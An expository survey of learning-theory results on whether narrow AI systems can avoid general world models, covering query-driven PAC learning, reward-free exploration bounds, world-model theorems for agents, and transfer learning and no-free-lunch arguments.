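The method returns a verdict with hundreds of separate proofs, one for each example. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, regards this as a drawback because people overseeing the system may want to inspect the knowledge behind its answers. The paper therefore gives a new method that returns explicit rules. The new method works backwards from the query, listing statements that would be enough to prove it. Whenever it reaches a statement that no example contradicts, it adds that statement to the knowledge base and continues as if the statement had been there from the start.

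Juba suggests fraud screening as one use. The query is the definition of a legitimate transaction, and the examples are transactions already known to be legitimate. The answer is known in advance, and the useful output is the set of observable properties that guarantee a transaction is legitimate. An auditor can then look more closely at future transactions that lack these properties.

Finding explicit rules can be harder than answering a query. Suppose half the birds in an aviary are swallows and half are finches, and the background knowledge includes the fact that both kinds fly. A one-line proof shows that each bird flies, so the earlier method accepts that they all do. A method that can only add single facts to its knowledge base fails, because neither "it is a swallow" nor "it is a finch" holds for all the birds. Juba gives an abstract version of this case as an example of a true query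 whose support the second method can't learn.

### Statements about every object

Each statement so far has been about a fixed list of facts, but a statement about every object of some kind stands for many facts. A rule relating three objects has a billion instances in a domain of a thousand objects, so writing out every instance soon becomes impractical.

In a first extension of this setting, Belle and Juba allow an infinite domain but limit queries to particular named individuals. Suppose the knowledge base includes the fact that everybody except Charles is a graduate student, and the query is whether Logan is one. The program can reason about just Charles, Logan and one arbitrary extra person, because everybody not named in the knowledge base or the query is interchangeable in the proof. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, point out that this approach checks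 a learned rule only on this small set of names, so the rule has no support from data about the rest of the domain.

Ge and Juba want to certify statements such as "all squirrels are grey" for the whole domain. Each example is now a partial view of an entire forest. The statement is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of forests have no squirrels of another colour. A forest with one such squirrel counts the same as a forest with many.

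This requires a condition called bounded concealment. Whenever a statement is false, the observed part of the example must reveal a counterexample with probability at least η. Without some such condition, no amount of computing makes learning possible. For example, if observers never record the colour of a squirrel that isn't grey, a region where every squirrel is grey and a region full of red ones can produce identical records. Learning takes more data when η is smaller. Distinguishing a statement that is always true from one that fails in more than 5% of forests, with 99% confidence, takes at least about 80 examples when half the violations are observed and at least about 3,900 when one in a hundred is.

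Whether real data meet the condition depends on why facts are missing. Juba's 2019 paper considers records in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each fact. A violation that involves k facts then shows up with probability at least 1/2^k, or about one in a thousand for ten facts. Surveys can be worse, because people with unusual incomes or unpopular opinions may be the ones who decline to answer, and their answers are the ones that would break a rule.

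Given bounded concealment, Ge and Juba's algorithm combines background knowledge and data into a single proof. In their example, the knowledge base contains the rule that all squirrels live in trees and eat nuts. In the data, every tree-dweller whose colour is recorded is grey, but some nut-eaters are not. The algorithm can therefore prove that squirrels are grey from the fact that they live in trees, but not from the fact that they eat nuts. The proof uses one premise from the knowledge base and one from the data, without listing individual squirrels.

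The number of examples it needs is on the order of

(N^(s−1)·log N + log(1/δ)) / (ηε),

where N counts the basic statements that the search uses and s is again the blackboard space. With N = 100, half of violations visible and the same accuracy as before, this comes to roughly 20,000 examples for s = 2, 2 million for s = 3 and 200 million for s = 4, ignoring constants. A proof of moderate length may need s to grow with the logarithm of N. The bounds are then quasipolynomial, which means that they grow faster than any fixed power of N but much more slowly than an exponential. For N = 100, N to the power log₂ N is about 2 × 10^13, while 2^N is about 10^30. That is a big improvement but still far too many examples to collect, so in practice the method depends on s being small. There is some reason for hope: Ge and Juba cite measurements by Ansótegui and colleagues, who found smaller values in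 many industrial logic problems than in difficult random ones.

The alternative is to learn a complete knowledge base first and consult it later. Juba notes that Valiant had already shown that a data set of reasonable size is enough to learn a large knowledge base soundly, so the main obstacle is computation. Most of that knowledge may be irrelevant to the query, and Ge and Juba conclude that answering the query can be efficient even when learning an unrestricted knowledge base is not. However, their method is guaranteed to find a proof only when the learned premises can be perfectly true, so one grey-brown squirrel in the data rules out the premise that no squirrel is grey-brown. The 2012 method could use supporting facts that were false for some of the birds, and Ge and Juba leave open how to recover that tolerance without weakening their guarantees.

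### What the stored examples still contain

Premise 1 therefore holds for computing time on at least one kind of task, which is checking whether a given statement is nearly always true. Fraud screening fits this description, and so does checking a program when its inputs are recorded but its internal steps are not. Translation and protein structure prediction fit it poorly because their users want a new output for every new input, so the hardness of prediction fully applies to them.

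The results give less support to premise 2, that narrow systems can do without a general world model. Juba's 2012 system has no explicit model of the aviary, but it keeps all the records and uses them again for each query. If the records also include the keepers' shifts and the times when the doors are unlocked, the same program can answer queries about those without retraining or code changes, because the query is an input. A company that let customers submit any query would be offering a general service, limited only by what its records cover and what short proofs can establish. Restricting customers to a single query would make the service narrow, but the system would still hold the same information.

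Knowing the query in advance lets an operator delete information. Answering the aviary question requires only the record of which birds eat fish, so the visitors could throw away everything else. Ge and Juba's algorithm also identifies the premises it uses, so an operator could keep "tree-dwellers are grey" and discard the forest data. The resulting system would be narrow in what it knows as well as in what it does. But the operator would need the broad data to find the premise, and would need it again for the next question. The operator saves computing time whether or not they delete anything, so the savings give them no reason to delete data.

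## What must an acting system learn to serve many goals instead of one?

Vapnik's third rule was that acting well may not require predicting well. The learners in the examples so far were given their data, but an agent has to collect its own, and what it sees next depends on what it does now.

Suppose a robot has to learn its way around a maze with 16 squares. The squares are its states, so the number of states S is 16. In each square it can try to move north, south, east or west, so the number of actions A is 4. The floor is slippery, so a move east might work 80% of the time in one square and 50% of the time in another, and at first the robot doesn't know these transition probabilities. After H moves, somebody puts it back at the start. H is called the horizon, and each run of H moves is an episode. A reward function gives the robot between 0 and 1 points for every move, depending on where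 it is and what it does. It might give 1 point for each move made at the exit and 0 for any other move. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy that earns as many points as possible. As in PAC learning, the learner may fall short of the best policy by a small amount ε, and there may be a small probability that it misses even this target.

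### One goal, twenty goals, every goal

A learner that has a single reward function from the start needs on the order of SA/ε² episodes, leaving out the horizon and logarithms. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that first explores the maze without any reward function. It is then given one and must produce a good policy from its records alone. Because the same records must work for every possible reward function, the learner needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, which is S times as many.

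The extra factor arises for the same reason as in the health survey, where learning the whole distribution over D combinations took about D times as many records as estimating one share. In the maze, each pair of a square and a move has its own distribution, which gives the chances of ending up in each of the S squares. A learner with one goal needs only a single average from each distribution, which is how good the resulting position is on average. To be ready for every goal, a learner needs the whole distribution, with D equal to S.

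Jin and colleagues' method treats each square in turn as a temporary goal and finds policies that reach it as reliably as possible. The robot then runs a random mixture of these policies, counts where its moves lead, and turns the counts into a table of estimated transition probabilities. Once it has a real goal, it uses the table to plan. The method can ignore any squares that are nearly impossible to reach, because no policy could collect many points there.

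Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the factor of S. In their hardest maze, corridors lead to many rooms. Every action in a room drops the robot into one of many pits, each almost equally likely. A reward function can put a large reward on one room, so the robot must go there, and smaller rewards of various sizes in the pits. To pick the best action for every arrangement of rewards, the learner must know most of the slight differences in the pits' probabilities. That takes on the order of SA/ε² visits to each room, and the number of rooms is itself proportional to S.

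This proof requires an unlimited supply of reward functions. Jin and colleagues left open what happens with a shorter list fixed in advance. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) found in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the factor of S then disappears. For N goals, their algorithm needs only about log N times as many episodes as for one. It explores without observing any reward, using a bonus for moves it has seldom tried to direct it to less familiar parts of the maze. The only information it needs about the goals during exploration is how many there will be.

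Here are the figures for a maze with 1,000 squares, four actions and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and the horizon:

| What the learner must be ready for | Order of episodes | Episodes here |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | SA/ε² | 400,000 |
| 20 goals, learned separately | 20 × SA/ε² | 8 million |
| 20 goals, explored jointly | ln 20 × SA/ε² | 1.2 million |
| Every goal | S²A/ε² | 400 million |

The third row probably overstates the effect of adding goals. The full bound that Zhang and colleagues prove adds ln N to another logarithm, which is present even for a single goal. With ten moves per episode, that other logarithm is about 28. Going from one goal to twenty adds 3, which raises the sum by about a tenth. Some growth with log N is still unavoidable when the learner has to estimate the rewards from samples, as a recommender system does if it has to learn from clicks what its users like.

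Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, estimates that preparing for every goal becomes worthwhile at about S goals. In this maze, learning a thousand goals one after another would indeed take 400 million episodes, the same as preparing for all of them. But the estimate assumes that the robot throws away its records and explores afresh for each goal. If it explores once for all N goals, it doesn't need 400 million episodes until ln N is about 1,000. N would then have more than 400 digits, which is more tasks than anyone will ever list.

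More recent work has settled how the number of episodes needed depends on the horizon. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) prove that being ready for every goal takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities may change from one step of an episode to the next. For a moderately long list of goals, their algorithm needs SAH³/ε², the same as the best possible rate for a single goal. This second rate applies only at high accuracy, when ε is below about 1/(SH), because another term in their bound dominates above that. For 1,000 squares and ten moves per episode, that threshold is 1 in 10,000.

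These results support premise 1 about as much as the health survey did. A developer can avoid a great deal of exploration by not preparing for every conceivable goal, but very little by cutting a list of a hundred goals to one. A learner with a single goal also gains little by leaving parts of the maze unexplored. Zhang and colleagues point out that their algorithm learns one task about as fast as a similar algorithm that uses the reward to decide where to go. Their algorithm visits every reachable square repeatedly, so a robot built for one task may end up with good records of the whole maze.

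### When the learner has to know its goal first

When an environment has too many states to list in a table, learners rely on features, which are a few numbers that describe each state and action, such as the distance to the nearest wall. A common assumption is that the long-run value of each action, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then has to find only a few weights for each step of the episode.

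Under this assumption, not knowing the goal can make learning impractical. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a maze that forks left or right at every step. A 40-step episode has about 275 billion routes through the forks, and exactly one leads to a special room. One of the room's two doors leads to the prize.

A robot that explores without a reward function has no information about which way to turn. Unless it makes about 11 billion runs, it has at least a 90% chance of never finding the room. The reward function it later receives contains directions to the room but no information about the doors. By then the robot can't go back to try them, so it has to guess. If it had had the reward function from the start, it could have followed the directions and opened both doors. For mazes of this kind, in which each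 move always has the same result, earlier work had shown that the number of runs needed to learn one known goal grows only as a power of the horizon H and the number of features, whereas without the goal it grows like 2^H.

This is a stronger argument for knowing the task in advance than anything in the table of episodes. It depends little on the number of tasks, since the robot in the forked maze has only one. The gap closes if the transition probabilities are also weighted sums of the features. In that case, an algorithm from Wang and colleagues can prepare for any number of goals with on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features. The gap also closes if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state, because the learner can then check directly what is behind each door. So the exponential gap applies to agents that must find their own way through an unfamiliar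 environment, with features that describe how good an action is but not where it leads.

### What an agent's choices give away

Premise 2 is about what the trained agent ends up containing, rather than how much data it must collect to learn. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation of its surroundings. If this were true of every agent, premise 2 would hold easily.

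*General agents contain world models* proves that it is false for agents that can achieve enough different goals. The proof uses two measures. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. "Reach the exit" has depth 1, and "fetch the key, then open the gate, then reach the exit" has depth 3. A goal may also offer alternatives, such as "fetch the key or find the guard". The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate may fall below that of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves some goal 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 81% of the time.

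The environment is like the maze. It has finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, the transition probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Now take an agent whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth up to n. Theorem 1 says that its choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

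For a move that succeeds 80% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 of the true probability when n = 11 and within 0.019 when n = 1,001. Greater depth can even compensate for an agent's poor performance. With δ = 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but the error at n = 1,001 is still at most 0.057.

The method is to offer the agent a choice and watch its first move. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often the robot succeeds in moving east from a certain square. The investigator gives it this goal: "Either go north first and then succeed in at most k of ten attempts to move east from that square, or go south first and then succeed in more than k." The robot can't influence how many of the ten attempts succeed, so its only real decision is the first move, which is a bet on whether more than k will succeed.

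If the true probability is 0.8, more than seven successes have a 68% chance, so for k = 7 a perfect robot goes south. At most eight successes have a 62% chance, so for k = 8 it goes north. From the switch between seven and eight, the investigator can infer that the typical number of successes is eight, and hence that the probability is near 0.8. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, because when the odds are nearly even, the wrong choice only slightly lowers its chance of success, so the error in the estimate depends on δ. More attempts make the estimate more accurate, but ten already require a goal of depth 21, since the robot must return to the square and then move in the right way each time.

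The "general agents" in the paper's title need little generality in the everyday sense. All the goals involve walking around one maze, and for each transition probability, the proof needs only a small set of them, one for each value of k. A warehouse robot that can carry out long and varied instructions in a single warehouse might meet the condition. The theorem would then imply that the robot has a model of that warehouse, but not that it knows anything about the city outside.

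The agent may also be ignorant of rare events. If a trapdoor opens once in a thousand steps, the bound for n = 11 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.015, which is fifteen times the true probability. An agent that is good only at short or common tasks can rely on a rough model that omits rare events.

The paper tests a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. With goals of depth 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly for the least experienced agents, as expected, since those agents didn't know the environment well. The method worked even though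 every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

The experiment provides less evidence about premise 2 than it seems to, because the designers built each agent around an explicit world model. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from their experience and planned with those estimates. The method did not use the estimates directly, but the agents were certain to contain the world model it was meant to find. A harder test would use agents that had learned to act without a built-in model.

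If the method scaled up, it might also help people supervise general agents. The paper suggests that overseers could extract a capable agent's model and use it to check the agent's plans before they are carried out. The extracted model would be most accurate for the agents that are best at long tasks. But even a maze with 1,000 squares and four actions has 4 million transition probabilities, each requiring several questions, and nobody can list the states of a real office or market.

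### Dice and fog

The original theorem covers agents that always see their state and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that may act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two sides of every either-or goal and succeed at least half as often as the best policy while revealing nothing.

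Cifuentes's proof also requires less generality from agents. In the original proof, every order of successes and failures counts as a separate alternative, so a goal with ten attempts has 1,024 of them. Cifuentes's proof needs only two. Suppose the true probability of success is 0.8. If the robot can bet on either ten successes in a row (an 11% chance) or one failure (20%), it bets on the failure. If the second option is instead two failures in a row (4%), it bets on the successes. For a perfect robot, these two choices are enough to place the probability between 0.755 and 0.835.

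The result for hidden states is odd, as Cifuentes admits. It holds even if all the squares look the same to the robot and it never has any idea where it is. Because the goals set no deadline, the robot can wander at random after its first move and will eventually make the necessary attempts without noticing. It only has to know the odds to make the right bet at the start. If people instead set goals in terms of what the robot can observe, it may achieve them perfectly without knowing the hidden layout. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Most real tasks have deadlines, so this extension is weaker evidence about practical agents than its title suggests.

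### Agents that look one step ahead

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem in *General agents contain world models* shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. Myopic agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action, don't need the transition probabilities. Even when such an agent is optimal, its choices are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for each probability.

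A robot next to the exit whose goal is to be there after one move only has to know which move is most likely to get it there. If it goes east, an observer learns that no other move has a better chance, but that chance could be 90% or 2%. All four moves could even be equally good, in which case any choice is optimal and the robot has no need to compare them. The proof uses this last possibility, because any choices the robot makes across all situations are consistent with a maze in which the moves make no difference.

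This is the clearest theoretical support for premise 2 that advocates of narrow AI have, since it describes a kind of agent that can be perfect at its task without a world model. The agent's goals can vary widely, as long as each is one step away. But it can do without a model because its horizon is short, and many useful narrow systems need to plan further ahead. A chess program has to plan for the end of the game, and a delivery robot has to plan its whole route.

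### One distant goal

Neither theorem covers an agent that works towards a single, distant goal. The method behind Theorem 1 relies on changing the goal and observing how the behaviour changes, but a robot that can only head for the exit will not respond to the investigator's bets. The robot's horizon is also too long for Theorem 2 to apply. Yet this is probably the most important case for narrow AI, because its advocates want to build systems that do one long task.

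Such an agent can do without a full model. In the maze with 1,000 squares, one policy for reaching the exit is a list with a single move for each square. Specifying one of four possible moves takes two bits, so the whole list takes 2,000 bits. If each move can end in any of five squares, a full model needs five probabilities for each of the 4,000 pairs of a square and a move, or 20,000 probabilities in all. The list can be the best possible policy for reaching the exit even though no one could reconstruct those probabilities from it, unless the maze is very regular.

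The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, seems to contradict this, because it is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* objects that Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under strong assumptions, they showed that a good controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that does the same thing in every state also fits this description, and it would be strange to call it a model of anything.

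Limiting a system to a single goal is less of a protection if its surroundings may change. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Suppose a lamp in the maze always lights up when a gate opens. The robot can tell from the transition probabilities how often a move leads to a lit lamp and an open gate, but not whether the gate switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit opens the gate. It can plan for any goal without knowing this as long as the maze stays the same. If somebody unscrews the bulb, the robot needs to know which causes which to predict whether the gate will still open.

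In this respect, adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. This is a problem for a developer who wants a narrow system to work reliably with little knowledge. A system that sorts parcels in one unchanging depot could work from a fixed list of responses. To sort parcels in a thousand depots, with new machines and staff every year, it would need some understanding of how depots work.

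### Networks trained on a single game

Chess and Othello have far too many positions for a network to store a move for each one, so a network that plays them well has to compute its moves from regularities in the game. One way to do this is to track the board and predict how it will change. A network that did so would have a world model, even though its designers didn't specify one.

Several studies suggest that this happens. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a network only on the written moves of Othello games, and Karvonen did something similar for chess in 2024. Neither network ever saw a board, but the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues examined an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares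 and can get them permanently stuck. The agent's designers had given it no model of the game and no planning procedure, but the researchers found signs that it had learned to plan.

One reason to be careful with this kind of evidence is the way researchers read the board from a network. They usually train a probe, a second program that takes the network's internal numbers as input and guesses, say, whether a given square is empty. A powerful probe might work out the board itself from whatever record of the moves the network keeps. *General agents contain world models* points out that it is then unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or the two together.

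The other problem is what counts as a world model. A map of the present position doesn't predict the next one, so it isn't a world model in the paper's sense. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that the term has no settled meaning and that researchers apply it to anything from learned simulators to video generators. The Othello network would qualify under Zhu's broad definition, which includes representations of an environment's state. The Sokoban study is more relevant to premise 3, because planning requires some idea of the results of one's actions.

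An agent might have a world model without using it. Theorem 1 proves only that anyone with the right questions could recover the transition probabilities from an agent's choices, and its proof leaves open whether the agent uses those probabilities when it plans. Similarly, a person could work out the layout of a town from a thorough set of bus timetables, although no driver uses them that way. Researchers can test this more directly in a network that plays a board game by changing the internal numbers that seem to represent one piece, then checking whether the network moves as though that piece had changed. If it does, the numbers affect its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* warns that such tests can be circular as proof that an agent has a world model, because expecting it to respond sensibly to the altered numbers more or less assumes that it already has a causal model.

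These networks seem to have learned only about their games. The record of an Othello game contains nothing about the players' lives, the company that trained the network or the computer it runs on, so the network couldn't learn about them. Narrow training thus produced a narrow world model, although premise 2 might have suggested it would produce none. How much this matters for safety depends on what an agent can do with such limited knowledge. A language model also starts with a single training task, predicting the next fragment of text, but it differs from the game networks in its data, which Zhu notes is full of events, actions and their consequences. A system whose only job is to persuade customers to renew their subscriptions has one task as well, and it will do the job better the more it knows about people.

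## When does broad training make a single task easier to learn?

The easiest way to teach a subscription-renewal system about people may be to train it on other tasks as well. The results on premise 1 so far compare answering particular questions with learning everything. They leave out transfer, which is the effect, good or bad, that learning one task has on performance at another. If transfer helps enough, a developer who wants a system for only one task may still do best by training it on many.

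### Combining unrelated measurements

One argument for breadth is Stein's paradox, which the statistician Charles Stein discovered in the 1950s. Anyone who estimates three or more quantities can reduce the total error by combining the data, even if the quantities are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues grant this statistical case for breadth.

Suppose a learner has to estimate ten unrelated quantities, such as the weight of a papaya and the depth of a lake. It has one noisy measurement of each, scaled so that every measurement has an expected squared error of 1. If it uses the measurements as its estimates, its total expected squared error is 10. Alternatively, it can guess each quantity before seeing the data, then move all ten measurements towards the guesses by the same fraction, 8/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the guesses. The closer the measurements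 are to the guesses, the larger this fraction is.

If every guess happens to be exactly right, the total error falls from 10 to 2. If every guess is off by 1, the total is below 6.5. With guesses that are all off by 10, the saving is only about 0.06, but the total never rises above 10, however bad the guesses are. (The proof assumes independent, bell-shaped noise.)

The guarantee covers only the total error. If nine guesses are right and the tenth is off by 5, the total falls to about 8, because the error on each of the nine drops from 1 to about 0.59. The error on the tenth rises to about 2.7, because the method pulls a decent measurement towards a bad guess. A developer who cares only about the tenth quantity would do better to ignore the other nine. Stein's paradox therefore supports breadth for somebody who wants many tasks done well on average, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement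 on any single task.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also object that the argument assumes all the data are safe to learn from. Pooling data may expose private information and makes it easier for malicious users to influence the result. For example, recommender systems that learn each person's tastes from similar people have given fake accounts a lot of influence over what real people see.

### Paying for a representation once

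Related tasks can save much more. Suppose a hundred tasks involve photographs of fruit, such as deciding whether the fruit is bruised, whether it is whole, or whether it is a papaya. A learner could look for a representation, which turns each photograph into a few numbers describing features like shape and texture. Each task then needs only a simple rule for combining those numbers.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, work out how much data it takes to learn a shared representation and reuse it on a new task. They write H for the class of candidate representations and F for the class of candidate rules. C(H) and C(F) measure the complexity of each class, which is roughly the number of examples needed to pick out a good member. With t tasks, the learner needs on the order of C(H) + tC(F) examples in total, because it learns the representation once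 and a separate rule for each task. After that, a new task takes only about C(F) examples, compared with about C(H) + C(F) from scratch.

With C(H) = 10,000, C(F) = 10 and t = 100, and leaving out constants and the accuracy required, the figures are:

| What the learner does | Order of examples | Examples here |
|---|---|---|
| Learns 100 tasks separately | t × (C(H) + C(F)) | 1,001,000 |
| Learns 100 tasks jointly | C(H) + tC(F) | 11,000 |
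| Learns a new task from scratch | C(H) + C(F) | 10,010 |
| Learns a new task with the shared representation | C(F) | 10 |

Joint training reduces the number of examples needed for the hundred tasks by a factor of 91, and for the next task by a factor of about a thousand. However, a developer who wants only that next task and has to collect all the data needs 11,010 examples with the other tasks and 10,010 without them. Broad training therefore makes a single task easier to learn when the other data already exist or are easy to get. This is common, as when a developer has few labelled medical scans but plenty of ordinary photographs.

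The saving also depends on the training tasks being diverse. Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the extra error on the new task by roughly

(1/ν) · √((C(H) + tC(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F)/m),

where n is the number of examples for each training task, m is the number for the new task, and ν measures diversity. To define ν, they consider every wrong representation the learner might settle on. Each one does some damage to the training tasks and some to the new task, even with the best rule for each. The tasks are diverse if the damage to the new task is never more than 1/ν times the average damage to the training tasks, apart from a small allowance.

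If none of the hundred fruit tasks depends on colour, the learner can use a representation that discards colour without doing worse on any of them. If the new task is to recognise ripe papayas, that representation is nearly useless, and no value of ν satisfies the condition. When ν is small, transfer still works but needs more data. With ν = 0.1, the formula requires a hundred times as much data from the training tasks, or 1.1 million examples, which is more than it takes to learn all hundred separately. The theorem also assumes that every task draws its photographs from the same source and that H contains a representation good enough for all of them.

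If the rules are weighted sums of ten numbers, the learner needs at least ten training tasks, because together they must depend on all ten. *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* (Xu and Tewari, 2021) proves that when each rule is itself a small neural network, the number of training tasks may have to grow like 2^d, where d is the number of features in the representation. For 30 features, that is about a billion tasks. The problem comes from complicated training tasks. A learner can train on tasks with simple rules and then go on to a harder one, so Xu and Tewari conclude that simpler tasks are better preparation.

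They also show that a single task with many outputs can be as good as many tasks. Developers have often trained image networks only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then reused them for other purposes. Sorting the photographs into a thousand categories is one task, but the network has to detect many different features to do it. So a system that provides a single service may have learned a broad representation without training on others.

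### A puzzle that networks learn only along with its parts

The theorems cover how much data a learner needs. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows that broad training can also make a task learnable when no practical amount of data from that task alone would be enough.

The puzzles are about parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each input has 64 ordinary digits and four control digits. When only the first control digit is on, the network has to give the parity of four particular ordinary digits, which are not identified for it. Each of the other control digits calls for the parity of a different four. In the composite task, all four control digits are on, and the network has to give the parity of all 16 of these ordinary digits.

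Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, typically in fewer than 200 million. They also trained another 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

Parity is hard for neural networks to learn because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 digits is right only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training makes small changes that reduce the error, and here almost no small change does. Four-digit parities have the same problem, but there are only 635,376 ways to choose four digits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Once a network can compute the four small parities, the composite task is just the parity of four values.

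Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the small parities in their first layer of neurons and combine them in the second. Networks with only one layer of neurons learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which supports this explanation. But even these single-layer networks did better than the networks trained on the composite task alone, so the use of two layers can't be the whole explanation.

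The networks that failed had enough information. By the formula for finite classes, 769 examples are enough to determine a rule of this kind to within 5% error with 99% confidence. A programmer who knew that the answer was a parity could treat each example as an equation with 64 unknowns. With about 80 examples, a laptop could then find the 16 digits almost instantly by ordinary algebra. Broad training made up for the networks' lack of a suitable method. Someone who knows the form of the answer can build in such a method, much as AlphaFold's designers built in facts of geometry.

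Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also point out that in many domains, developers can train a narrow system on data from that domain alone. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a huge collection of text.

The breadth that helped was also very limited. The four simple tasks were parts of the composite task, and a network that has learned all five can still only compute the parity of some digits. A developer who can identify the parts of a task can train on those parts and still end up with a narrow system. The result is a greater problem for premise 2, that narrow systems can do without a general world model, when the parts of a task come from many different domains. A system that writes hospital software has to understand English instructions and the work of nurses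 and pharmacists, and nobody has a complete list of what else it needs.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a formal argument against breadth, based on the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Suppose a learner has been told whether each of three papayas out of four is tasty, and every possible labelling of the four is equally likely. The fourth papaya is then equally likely to be tasty or not, whatever the other three labels are, so every way of predicting it is right half the time. In larger problems too, no method beats any other on cases it hasn't seen when results are averaged over all possible labellings, so a method can do well on some problems only by doing badly on others.

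Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources must be divided among tasks, which leaves almost nothing for each one in the extreme case of infinitely many tasks. They think a system that folds both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to fold proteins as well as a specialist, unless it has specialised parts inside. Some general models do work this way, using different subsets of their parameters for different requests.

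The theorem only weakly supports this conclusion because it also applies to specialists. AlphaFold would do no better than any other program if performance were averaged over every conceivable way for chains of amino acids to fold. It succeeds because real proteins fold in regular ways. The argument about resources assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but in the fruit example each of the hundred tasks required 110 examples when learned jointly and 10,010 when learned alone. The exception for specialised parts is also large, since it allows a single general service to contain as many specialists as it needs.

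Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real data are nothing like a random draw from all possible data. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Almost no random string has a program much shorter than itself, and the chance of one even 20 binary digits shorter is below one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are random in this way, no model of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough data set. But trained networks can compress real labels substantially.

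They also found that learning methods suited to one kind of real data tend to suit others. They arranged tables of airline delays and ad clicks as if they were images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still found rules compact enough to guarantee much of the networks' accuracy on new cases. Untrained language models also assigned higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones.

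This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every subject needs its own learning method. It leaves open whether one trained system should cover every subject, because a developer could use the same method to train a thousand separate specialist systems.

### When other data hurt or can't be trusted

Goldfeder and colleagues' better argument is negative transfer, where training on other tasks worsens performance. Tasks may compete for space in a network, or learning one may undo changes needed for another. Xu and Tewari identify a cause that remains even with unlimited data and space. If a representation is perfect for the training task but not for the new one, the learner may settle on it, and more data from the training task will never correct the mistake. The fruit tasks that ignored colour are an example.

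Data from other tasks can fail to help even when exactly the same rule is best for every task. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves this for a learner that has N data sets of n examples each and is judged on one of the tasks. If the learner is told how informative each data set is about that task, its error can keep falling as N grows. Without that information, when labels are noisy, no method can guarantee any improvement from additional data sets.

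In a simplified version of their construction, ten good laboratories and 10,000 bad ones each run five tests to find out whether a chemical is toxic. The good ones always get the right result, while the bad ones get random results. All ten good laboratories report five identical results, but so do about 625 of the bad ones, split roughly evenly between "toxic" and "safe". The difference between those two groups is typically 20 or so, which is enough to outweigh the ten good laboratories. Even the best method of judging from all these results is right only about two times in three, whereas a single test is enough if someone identifies one good laboratory.

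Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a learner can come close to the best possible result given only a ranking of the data sets by relevance, without knowing exactly how relevant each one is. When the labels have little noise, the learner doesn't need even the ranking, because pooling all the data works nearly as well as any method.

More tests per laboratory would also solve the problem in this example. With 20 tests each, a bad laboratory's results would all agree only about once in 500,000 times, so the good laboratories would stand out. But in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) make the better sources noisy too, so that none stands out, and prove that the learner can still fail no matter how many examples it has for each task.

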